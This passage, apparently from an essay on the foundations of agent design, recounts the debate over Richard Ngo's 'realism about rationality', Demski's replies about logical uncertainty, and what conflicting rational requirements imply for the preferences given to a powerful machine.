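Others doubt that the ideal behind the requirements exists. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 to describe a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism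 and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was just as messy, so he was skeptical of work on ideal agents.

One participant in the debate that followed pointed out that better algorithms are often more complicated. The school method of multiplying two *n* by *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. A method that takes about *n*^2.8 steps is harder to describe, and those that take about *n*^2.4 are far harder still. A highly capable mind might likewise be a collection of special tricks. Another participant replied that early astronomers who assumed planets move in perfect circles were wrong, but their search for a simple rule led to the right one, while people who expected only exceptions had no starting point. Ngo answered that looking for a simple rule works for planets, but that experiment works better for studying what makes people happy or start-ups succeed.

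Ngo's doubts would seem to threaten Demski's work on logical uncertainty, but Demski denied that the work depended on realism. Demski argued that rationality might well be like fitness, but that biologists still needed the theory of evolution. A critic responded that engineers can build only on concepts that give very precise predictions, as those of physics do. Demski answered that a security argument needs to rest on few assumptions, each of them very likely, but doesn't need a precise model of everything.

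Ngo later restated the doubt by comparing rationality to fitness. We can compare the fitness of two animals, but "perfect fitness" makes no sense, and perhaps perfect rationality doesn't either. This is a stronger objection to AIXI than to logical induction. As Demski pointed out, the market criterion describes how a reasoner with limited resources improves, and doesn't define rationality by an ideal endpoint. Ngo has since reversed position and now endorses something close to the realism that the original essay described.

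The dispute affects what someone should do when they discover that their requirements conflict. Ngo's essay grew out of a conversation in which a friend insisted that nobody can simply accept a contradiction in their moral views, any more than they can accept as an axiom that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). Ngo answered that morality is more like taste in food. People have a taste for consistency among their other tastes, and they may ignore it if the others are strong enough.

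If the friend is right, at least one of Christiano's conditions is a mistake, and more thought may reveal which. Methuselah may have no mistake to find, though, if Ngo's original view is right. He can go on wanting ever longer lives and accept some odd choices between lotteries that no one will ever offer him. A designer who gives a powerful machine the same preferences has less justification for accepting such choices, because the machine may come to believe that it faces such a lottery every time it acts.
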